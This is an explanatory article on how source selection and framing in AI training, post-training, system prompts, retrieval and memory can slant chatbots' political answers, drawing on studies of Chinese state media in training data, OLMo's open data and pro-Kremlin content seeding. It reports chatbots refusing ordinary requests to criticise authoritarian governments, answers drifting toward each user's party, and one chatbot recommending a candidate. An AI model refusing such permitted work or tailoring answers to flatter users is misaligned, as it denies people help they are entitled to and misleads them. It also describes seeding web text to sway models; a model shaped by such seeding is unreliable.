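# How AI developers could shape public narratives through the choice of sources and the framing of answers

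## Where a chatbot's account of events comes from

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. People use chatbots to find out about subjects such as wars, elections and taxes. The answers usually contain a narrative, a shared account of what happened, who caused it and what it means.

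Companies that build AI models ("developers") influence public narratives mainly through source selection and framing. Source selection means deciding which texts a model learns from or which pages it consults when it answers. Framing means presenting the same facts so that some aspects, causes or judgments stand out. Neither requires false statements, and readers can miss both more easily than hard propaganda, which is crude and openly partisan. Both more closely resemble soft propaganda, which looks like ordinary news or entertainment.

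A chatbot has a slant if its answers consistently lean toward one political side, whether or not anyone intended it. Latent bias is slant that a model shows when nobody has told it to take a side, while prompted bias is slant that follows from an explicit instruction to take one. Almost any chatbot will write a one-sided speech in favour of tariffs if a user asks, but the speech is poor evidence of how it answers someone who only wants to know what the tariffs did.

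### One question, from training data to answer

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy had volunteers ask ChatGPT a set of political questions for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). One was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" An accurate answer could open with consumer prices, factory jobs, customs revenue or relations with Canada. Which topic comes first, and how much room the others get, depends on choices that different people made at different times, some long before the user typed anything.

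The earliest choices concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a huge collection of documents, much of it from the web, and the model goes through it predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable. Every token counts toward these adjustments, so text that is plentiful or repeated has more influence. If fifty articles link tariffs to higher prices for every one that links them to reopened steel mills, the model will tend to give the first link more probability, unless the context or later training favors the second.

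Engineers at the developer decide what text to collect, what to filter out as junk and how heavily to weight each kind. Publishers have some say, since they can block the collecting software or sell access. Outsiders see very little of this. A few open projects release their full training data, but most commercial developers do not. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on research into how language models handle politics, cites an index showing meaningful declines in developers' transparency.

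After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it how to answer, using chosen examples and ratings. In one common method, raters compare two answers to the same question, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. The raters may be people or other AI models, and they usually follow written guidelines. If the guidelines favour answers that give both the benefits and the drawbacks of a policy, an answer about tariffs will probably include both.

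Some developers publish their goals for this stage, but they seldom publish the ratings themselves. According to *LLM Civic Discourse*, Anthropic aims at political even-handedness, OpenAI tries to keep ChatGPT free of political bias mainly by seeking "objectivity", and Google's Gemini has been much more likely than its rivals to avoid discussing politicians and elections altogether. The primer also cites research in which training a model for truthfulness gave it a left-leaning bias. A developer who wanted only accuracy could therefore produce a slanted model unintentionally. This complicates the primer's claim that the political outputs of models are not accidental, because the developers' decisions behind those outputs can have political effects without having political aims.

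Once the model is in service, the operator adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. The operator may be the developer or another business that rents the model. The software places these instructions before the user's question and the model processes both together, so a line about presenting several views on disputed policies takes effect at once, without retraining. An operator can change the line in an afternoon, as xAI has done with its chatbot Grok. Some companies publish their system prompts. When a company does not, outsiders can ask its chatbot the same questions every week and look for a sudden shift in the answers. *LLM Civic Discourse* reports that this kind of monitoring has caught companies making unannounced changes in how they moderate politically sensitive topics. A shift alone does not show whether the cause was a new prompt,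 a new model or a separate filter.

Pretraining data stop at a cut-off date, so a chatbot needs retrieval to report something like last month's prices. Retrieval means looking up web pages or documents while answering and basing the answer on them. The software turns the question into one or more search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list, and the model receives the text of some of those pages along with the question. The developer designs this procedure, but the search engine's ranking and whether publishers allow access to their pages also affect the result.

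Outsiders can see more of retrieval than of any other stage, because many products cite their sources. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presented a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 closely fought races. Accuracy varied substantially between products, and the study found significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions. The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each. Citations show which pages a product displayed, but not which pages it fetched and then dropped, or why it ranked pages as it did.

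Two people who ask about the tariffs at the same moment may still get different answers, because some chatbots store information about the user. ChatGPT condenses earlier conversations and uses them to tailor later replies, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. OpenAI designed this system, but users supply the material, mostly without thinking about it, and can switch memory off. To measure the effect of memory, the Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the user's own account twice with memory on and twice with it off, so that the researchers could measure how much answers differ by chance. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing whether memory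 had been on.

With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift. The difference in slant between answers with and without memory also exceeded what chance variation alone would produce, by about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The judges found no substantial change in sources or tone, and the difference seems to have come from what the answers stressed. These figures are preliminary, and they may understate how far answers depend on the person asking, because a model with memory "off" can often still access the user's full name and rough location. Nothing in the audit suggests that OpenAI wanted its product to lean toward each user's party, and a system built to be relevant to the user could do so without anyone intending it.

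Finally, the model writes the answer token by token, with some randomness in each pick. The user sees that whole answer but not the answers other people received. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Other chatbots and other wordings can give different results. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a voter, a self-described liberal Democrat, who wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, in the Los Angeles mayoral race. She asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. The voter had stated her political side, so the advice is closer to prompted than to latent bias, but the chatbot chose between two candidates who might both have suited her.

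### Agenda-setting and framing

Media researchers described both effects long before chatbots existed. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked which issues mattered most and compared the answers with the space and time that newspapers, magazines and television news gave to each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for major news items. This influence is called agenda-setting. By covering some subjects more than others, the media affect what people regard as important, whether or not they change people's opinions.

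A correlation in one town cannot show which way the influence ran, since editors might have printed what their readers already cared about. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982) addressed that objection by experiment. They edited television newscasts so that some viewers saw more about a particular problem, such as weak national defence, and those viewers generally came to rate it as more important. The theory needs some adjustment for chatbots, because the user picks the subject, but the answer still determines which parts of it come up. Someone who asks about tariffs and reads four paragraphs on grocery bills may come away thinking that tariffs matter mainly because of their effect on grocery bills.

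Robert Entman's *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. A frame need not do all four. Two answers about tariffs can draw on the same accurate statistics and still frame the issue differently. An answer that starts with grocery bills makes the cost of living the problem and the tariffs its cause, so repeal looks like the natural remedy. If the answer starts with a closed factory, the problem is lost work, foreign subsidies are a likely cause, and the same tariffs look like the remedy.

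Researchers use the word "framing" for two rather different things, and much confusion follows. In one, the wording changes and the fact stays the same. The standard example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600, and to choose between two programmes. The first group read these options:

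- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: a one-third probability that all 600 will be saved, and a two-thirds probability that nobody will.

Of this group, 72% chose A. A second group had the same story with other wording:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: a one-third probability that nobody will die, and a two-thirds probability that all 600 will.

Only 22% chose C, yet A and C describe the same outcome, 200 alive and 400 dead, and B and D describe the same gamble. All four options have the same expected number of survivors, since ⅓ × 600 = 200. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to people avoiding risk when they think about gains and accepting it when they think about losses. David Mandel (2014) disputed that the wordings are equivalent. He argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and in his experiments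 the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly".

The other kind of frame changes which facts the text stresses. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) showed students one of two local television reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The reports used different material about the same event, rather than the same material in different words. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to tolerate the Klan's rallies and speeches.

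Political scientists call the two kinds equivalency frames and emphasis frames, and each needs a different test. For an equivalency frame, a researcher can show that the two wordings mean the same thing and attribute any difference in people's choices to the wording. That test doesn't work for an emphasis frame, because a viewer who becomes warier of a rally after hearing about possible violence may be reasoning well from what the report contained. There is also no obvious neutral version to compare against, because every answer leaves something out. The small tilt in the Princeton audit seems to have been one of emphasis.

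### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of the share of US adults who use chatbots for political information in 2026 range from 8% to 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found that 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed in October were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, mostly about candidates and issues. The 40% estimate comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, as cited by the Center for Information Technology Policy, which attributes the difference to how the pollsters asked their questions. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots.

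Pew's estimates of how many Americans get news from chatbots depend heavily on the answer choices it offers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that in February 2026 about half of US adults used chatbots and 13% used them to get news. Pew put the news question only to chatbot users, who could answer only yes or no (Pew Research Center, 2026). Six months later, Pew offered a scale from "often" to "never". *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes and another 20% did so rarely, for a total of 35%. Growth cannot explain most of the gap between 13% and 35%, because the same scale had already produced a figure of 25% in 2025. Many people who "rarely" get news from a chatbot evidently answer "no" when the only choices are yes and no. Just 1% named chatbots as their preferred way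 of getting news.

Far more people see AI answers in the summaries that Google and other search engines put above their results than by going to a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. It also reports that 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier, though some of the rise may only mean that people notice them more. In the February survey, 60% said they read the summaries. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites a Pew finding that a summary cuts clicks through to websites by half, so fewer readers reach the pages it was drawn from.

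## Chinese state news in the training data of Western chatbots

In pretraining, a text has the same effect on a model whether a reporter researched it or a government office dictated it. China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that supervises the media, regularly sends newspapers text to print, and parts of that text spread across the web, where developers collect training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text in six linked studies, published in Nature in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. They conclude that government control of the media already makes some answers from commercial chatbots more favourable to the governments that exercise it, especially in those countries' own languages. They concede that none of the six studies proves this alone.

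The team uses "state-coordinated media" to mean news that a government has scripted or curated, whether or not the outlet says so. Its Chinese sample includes 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. Both party and commercial papers printed these articles. The rest of the sample is 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and openly carries approved content.

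### Scripted text on ordinary websites

The researchers searched for the state articles in CulturaX, an open training dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages. They compared the articles with the dataset's almost 190 million Chinese documents by looking for shared sequences of five words. Their similarity score runs from 0, for no shared sequences, to 1, for identical ones, and they counted 0.2 or more as a match. A copied article can score low because its web page also contains menus, advertisements and bits of other articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

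More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The researchers also report that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia, but they got that figure by comparing text matches with a count of web addresses. When they matched the text of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

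Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery maker. Most matching pages reproduce passages rather than whole articles, and many of the passages are stock official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet.

A reader of a party newspaper can see its name and discount what it prints, but that name is missing when a model trains on the same scripted paragraph from a machinery maker's website. The paragraph's effect on the model mixes with that of millions of other documents, and the chatbot's eventual answer doesn't name a source. Waight and colleagues describe this process as "effectively laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text".

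CulturaX is open, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their models' training data. The researchers therefore looked for memorised text, because a model can sometimes complete a passage that appeared many times in its training data. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media and about as many from the rest of CulturaX, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and compared the models' endings with the real ones. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn the model's ending into the real one was less than 40% of the length of the longer ending.

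The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for ordinary web phrases. For comparison, earlier research estimated that a model with six billion parameters could reproduce about 1% of its training data. One weakness of the test is that many of the phrases are slogans a model could have learned from almost any official page, such as the formula that links Xi Jinping Thought to the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". The team also tested short passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of them.

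### "Is China an autocracy?"

Finding state news in the data does not show that it changes answers. The ideal test would be to train a large commercial model twice, with and without the state news, but outsiders cannot do that. Waight and colleagues instead used Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that anyone can download and that had been trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates, and random web pages from CulturaX that did not match the state articles. They then gave every version the same post-training in English.

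The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. If the extra training had made no difference, each version would have won about half of these comparisons. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model won almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also raised the share, but by less. The answers to one question after 64,000 documents, translated and shortened here, illustrate the difference:

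| Extra training | "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds concentrated power |
| Random Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| State-controlled news without a script | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

The comparison between the two kinds of news is the most informative part because both came from state-controlled outlets and covered similar events, so the subject matter probably doesn't explain why the scripted articles had the stronger effect. But the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial product. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to offset the new articles, which were added last, when training tends to have a stronger effect. The team repeated the experiment with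 Llama 3.1 but still advises caution about the result for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

The extra training affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English changed too, but less. A model predicts text from the tokens that come before it, and Chinese and English mostly use different tokens, so a question in Chinese makes continuations from Chinese documents more likely. If those documents often describe the political system as a people's democracy, the answer is likely to include that phrase. When asked the same question in English, the model draws more on English documents, where other descriptions are common. The model uses some of its parameters for several languages, so training in one can still affect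 another.

### The same questions in two languages

If commercial models had learned from state-coordinated media, they should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. In a test whose design they had registered in advance, the researchers put 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects to GPT-3.5, each in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared each pair of answers, which had been translated into one language to hide which was which. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% for the rest, which is close to chance.

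They then used AI judges to cover 828 questions about six countries and four models. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt came out as more favourable in these shares of comparisons:

- Claude Sonnet: 68.8%
- Claude Opus: 88.2%
- GPT-3.5: 72.6%
- GPT-4o: 84.0%

The difference was more consistent in each company's larger model. Chinese prompts also tended to produce more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea, but answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

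Researchers write tidier questions than ordinary people do, so the team repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, half the users wanted text for purposes such as school essays and work tasks, while 30% wanted information or an opinion. Favourable wording from a Chinese state source can therefore end up in an essay under a student's name.

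The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. One government's control over the media can then affect much of the material in that language. Vietnamese and Turkmen qualify, but Spanish and Arabic do not, because no single country has such a large share of their speakers. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to the same four models in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little or were slightly harsher in the national language.

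### Other explanations

The most serious rival explanation is that Chinese writers, on average, write more favourably about China than English-language writers do, whether or not the state scripts their work. The Llama experiment gives this some support, since even random Chinese web pages made answers more favourable. But the 37-country study suggests that this is not the full explanation. If people wrote more warmly about their own country, models' answers should be more favourable to Denmark in Danish and to Norway in Norwegian, but they are not.

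The cross-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark in many other ways. Some have few web pages in their language, and a model may write blander answers in a language that is rare in its training data. To check whether some languages make answers warmer in general, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, and the pattern did not appear. They also replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language and got similar results in all but one case. These checks make a general effect of language unlikely, but they cannot separate the effect of scripted news from that of censorship, which removes criticism, or of self-censorship by ordinary people. Waight and colleagues regard scripting and censorship as two parts of state media control, so this matters more for their narrower claim about scripted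 news than for their overall claim.

There is also evidence that later training can weaken or even reverse the orientation one would expect from the language a model was trained on. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four models built on the same base but adapted for different linguistic communities, using questions about ten disputed wartime narratives, including the status of Crimea and the killings at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the model adapted for Russian speakers rejected Russian disinformation most strongly, and the one adapted for Ukrainian users resisted it least.

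AI models judged most of the comparisons in the Nature paper, with GPT-4o rating the OpenAI models and Claude Opus rating Anthropic's. A judge could have the same slant as the model it rates. To correct for this, the researchers had people label a sample from the Chinese–English test, but the corrected estimates were almost the same. The test judged only by people also showed an effect in the same direction.

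These percentages measure how often one answer beats another, not how far apart the two answers are. An 88% win rate could come from one warmer adjective in most pairs or from a flat denial that China is an autocracy. The autocracy example shows that large reversals can happen after heavy retraining of a small model, but not how often users of commercial chatbots encounter them.

### Newer models

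The paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the time it appeared, the companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The team therefore repeated several studies on models that were current in spring 2026 and put the results on a project website. According to its page *Model Audit*, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The team also replaced the single judge with a panel of six AI judges from different developers, which reduces the risk that a model in effect grades its own answers.

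The researchers also changed how they treated refusals. In the paper, they sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and the refusals usually lost. On the website, they dropped every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new results therefore cover only the questions that each model answered in both languages.

The gap between a chatbot's answers in different languages is an incomplete measure of slant, because a chatbot can be heavily slanted in all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese developer works under government rules on political content, had a small gap because its English answers also strongly favoured Beijing. *Cross-Model Audit* also compared models with each other in the same language and combined all the wins and losses into one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both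 languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

The 37-country pattern also held for newer models, including GPT-5.5. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases from memory. Part of that rise may come from differences in the test, because the newer models were told to continue the text directly and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. Within each generation, however, models completed state phrases more often than ordinary web text.

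### State media from 136 countries

Many governments besides China's publish news that is free to copy. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text for training models. Their definition of state media ranges from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets whose editorial line a government controls. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

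Two changes explain most of the increase. Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold because publishers started to block the software that collects web pages. When newspapers keep their work from AI companies, a larger share of the news in the training data comes from governments that make theirs freely available.

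The 93% is a share of a small total, since state media of every kind made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl. Li and colleagues also applied 2025 labels to all years, and their source had just reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still rises, from 33% to 82%.

In smaller languages, state media can make up a large part of a model's training data. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets. Norwegian Nynorsk has a similar share, 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters. For Chinese, Li and colleagues found only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% the Nature team found in CulturaX. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while the Nature team also counted passages copied elsewhere. About 12% of the Nature team's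 matches came from known government or news sites, so the two results are compatible, and a filter that blocks only official websites would miss most of the text.

State outlets in the articles also frame the same event differently. Russian outlets wrote in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia had "annexed" it. To test whether such articles directly affect answers, Li and colleagues had four older models read state media before answering questions about 251 disputed territories. Articles from one claimant's outlets moved answers toward that country's claim, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. When the models could draw on media from all claimants, their answers varied less between languages. But they also agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy, though its authority on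 who owns a contested territory is debatable.

### Criticism of authoritarian leaders

In a test for the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on content decisions at Meta, chatbots were more likely to refuse to criticise governments that punish criticism. For the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers sent ten commercial models identical requests in English from an address in Australia. The requests, which included a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, were about leaders and institutions in ten places. On average the models refused 34% of the requests about the five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of the requests about the other five. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) presented this as a contrast with Western leaders,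 but the other five also included Japan, Taiwan and Chile.

Results differ widely between models, which the average does not show. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and produced all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers or limericks for any country, so the pattern is avoidable.

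These refusals differ in some ways from the finding about Chinese state news. The prompts were in English, and when the models did give opinions, they more often recommended supporting governments in the freer group. They also more often advised against joining protests in the restrictive countries, usually because of legal or physical danger. Caution about users' safety would explain that advice better than bias in favour of the rulers, but it is a weaker explanation for refusing to help someone in Australia write a limerick. The Oversight Board could not determine whether the refusals came from training data, post-training or deliberate restrictions. Some models cited local laws, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

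### Unintended influence and deliberate seeding

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been indirect and unintentional. Beijing wrote its scripts for Chinese readers, and there is no evidence that it meant to change American chatbots or that American developers wanted to help it. Developers used large web collections, which included the scripts, because they were available and cheap. The researchers also found signs of similar influence from official vaccination schedules, which suggests that any institution can affect answers if it publishes a lot of text in consistent wording, particularly in a language with few other sources. They worry that governments now have a reason to influence chatbots deliberately.

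Operators of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, already seem to be trying to influence chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers removed the network from their own training data, puts its 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's content in Common Crawl and signs that models had absorbed some of it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of successful manipulation in a small test and attributed references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in reliable coverage. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a larger audit,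 found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, and that when they give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers from two models, but it chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Results also vary by language. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found that during Latvia's 2026 election, four AI assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian and 4.0% of answers in Latvian. It attributed the difference mainly to retrieval, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

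## What the open training data of OLMo shows about choosing sources

Waight and colleagues could only infer what commercial models had learned from, because most developers keep their training data secret. But the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data for every stage of training its OLMo models, along with the software that prepared the data. Outsiders can therefore count the political texts in the data, trace the choices that put them there and compare the texts with the models' answers.

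### Left- and right-leaning documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of a small version of OLMo 3, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They also sampled RefinedWeb and the Pile, two open collections that other developers used to train Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two AI models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its vocabulary, its political positions and what it covered or left out. When only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers kept the other model's left or right label. When one label was left and the other right, they always used the label from the same model.

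| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
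| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than nine in ten documents in every collection were neutral, a label that covers both cake recipes and balanced articles about taxation. Among the rest, left-leaning documents always outnumbered right-leaning ones. The imbalance was greatest in the post-training data, which also had the least political content. Only 523 of the 144,927 example answers in the sample were right-leaning. Some of the imbalance may come from safety training rather than party politics. Stereotypes, discrimination and harmful requests are frequent topics in the post-training data, and an answer that urges respect for minorities can easily read as left-leaning.

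The labels are imperfect. On 2,923 news articles that people had rated, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than measured. But the models' instructions could make the imbalance look larger than it is, because they follow American party politics and list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax", the tax's legal name, as a left-leaning one.

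Ceron and colleagues also checked the result against the web addresses of 94 popular US news outlets. Between 80% and 86% of the slanted pages they could match came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were classed as left-leaning, so this check is better evidence of which American news sites are popular than of what the curators preferred.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both often cover the federal government, climate change and China. The left-leaning ones give more coverage to racial and sexual minorities, gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones to taxation, markets, Christianity, gun laws and policing. A curator who removes sources from one side therefore also removes coverage of the subjects that side discusses more, which is closer to agenda-setting than to framing.

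### From web pages to a training set

According to the institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the team started with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, the archive that also supplied CulturaX. The snapshots contained 252.6 billion documents, counting repeated visits to the same page. About 3.2 billion web documents ended up in the training mix.

The first choice is which sites to collect. The team used Common Crawl and so accepted its coverage, including the gaps left by publishers who block its software. The extra pretraining of Llama 2 on Chinese news showed that the choice of outlet can change a model's answers. In an earlier study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues gave two early models extra training on partisan news and social media posts, and the models' answers to a political questionnaire moved toward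 the side the texts took. Li and colleagues note that such biases also carried over to practical tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

Simple rules then removed 84.6% of OLMo's documents. The rules, none of which refers to politics, target spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages in languages other than English.

The software then deleted exact copies, followed by near-copies that differed only in details such as headers, and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 English words), keeping at least one copy of each. This cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion and changed whose words count most in training. If 300 newspapers print the same agency report or government script, the raw pages contain it 300 times, while the cleaned data may contain it only once. Repeated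 short slogans remain because they fall below the 500-byte limit.

How thoroughly a developer removes duplicates greatly affects how many state media articles remain in the training data. The FineWeb collections remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Li and colleagues calculate that doing both would shrink their 118 million state media articles to 58 million.

A quality filter is harder to inspect than a rule against short pages. It is usually a small program that learns to tell good examples from ordinary web pages, then scores everything else by its resemblance to the good ones. The meaning of "quality" therefore depends on the examples, which differed between OLMo and GPT-3. OLMo's good examples included conversations with chatbots and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, while OpenAI had used books, Wikipedia and another selection of web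 pages for GPT-3.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on American school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. In the United States, location and education correlate with how people vote, so a filter like this could change the political balance of the training data even without any political rules. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) likewise found that quality classifiers can respond to features of a text that have little to do with its quality.

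The last step sets the mixing weights, which determine how much of each kind of text goes into training. The OLMo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, including politics, and split each topic into 20 levels of quality. It then trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each did on a set of test tasks, and calculated which mixture should do best. That mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software. Within a topic, the team could drop the lowest-scoring pages and repeat the best ones up to seven times.

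The team judged the filters, the removal of duplicates and the weights by benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so the results can't show how these choices affected political answers. But a search for better scores in those subjects can have the side effect of changing how much political text a model is trained on. Nothing in the team's report suggests that they wanted a political effect.

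#### A worked example

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 accurate articles about tariffs. Of these, 600 present tariffs mainly as a cost to shoppers (frame A) and 400 mainly as protection for factory jobs (frame B). A quality filter keeps 80% of the A articles and 40% of the B articles, perhaps because more of the B articles come from small local sites with poorly formatted pages.

| Step | Frame A | Frame B | Share of A |
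|---|---|---|---|
| Articles collected | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After the filter | 480 | 160 | 75% |
| After using the A sources twice | 960 | 160 | about 86% |

Nobody has altered an article, and none of them is false. The shift is large because the steps multiply. At the start there are 1.5 A articles for each B article. The filter keeps A at twice the rate of B, and the weights then double A again:

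(600 ÷ 400) × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) × 2 = 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6

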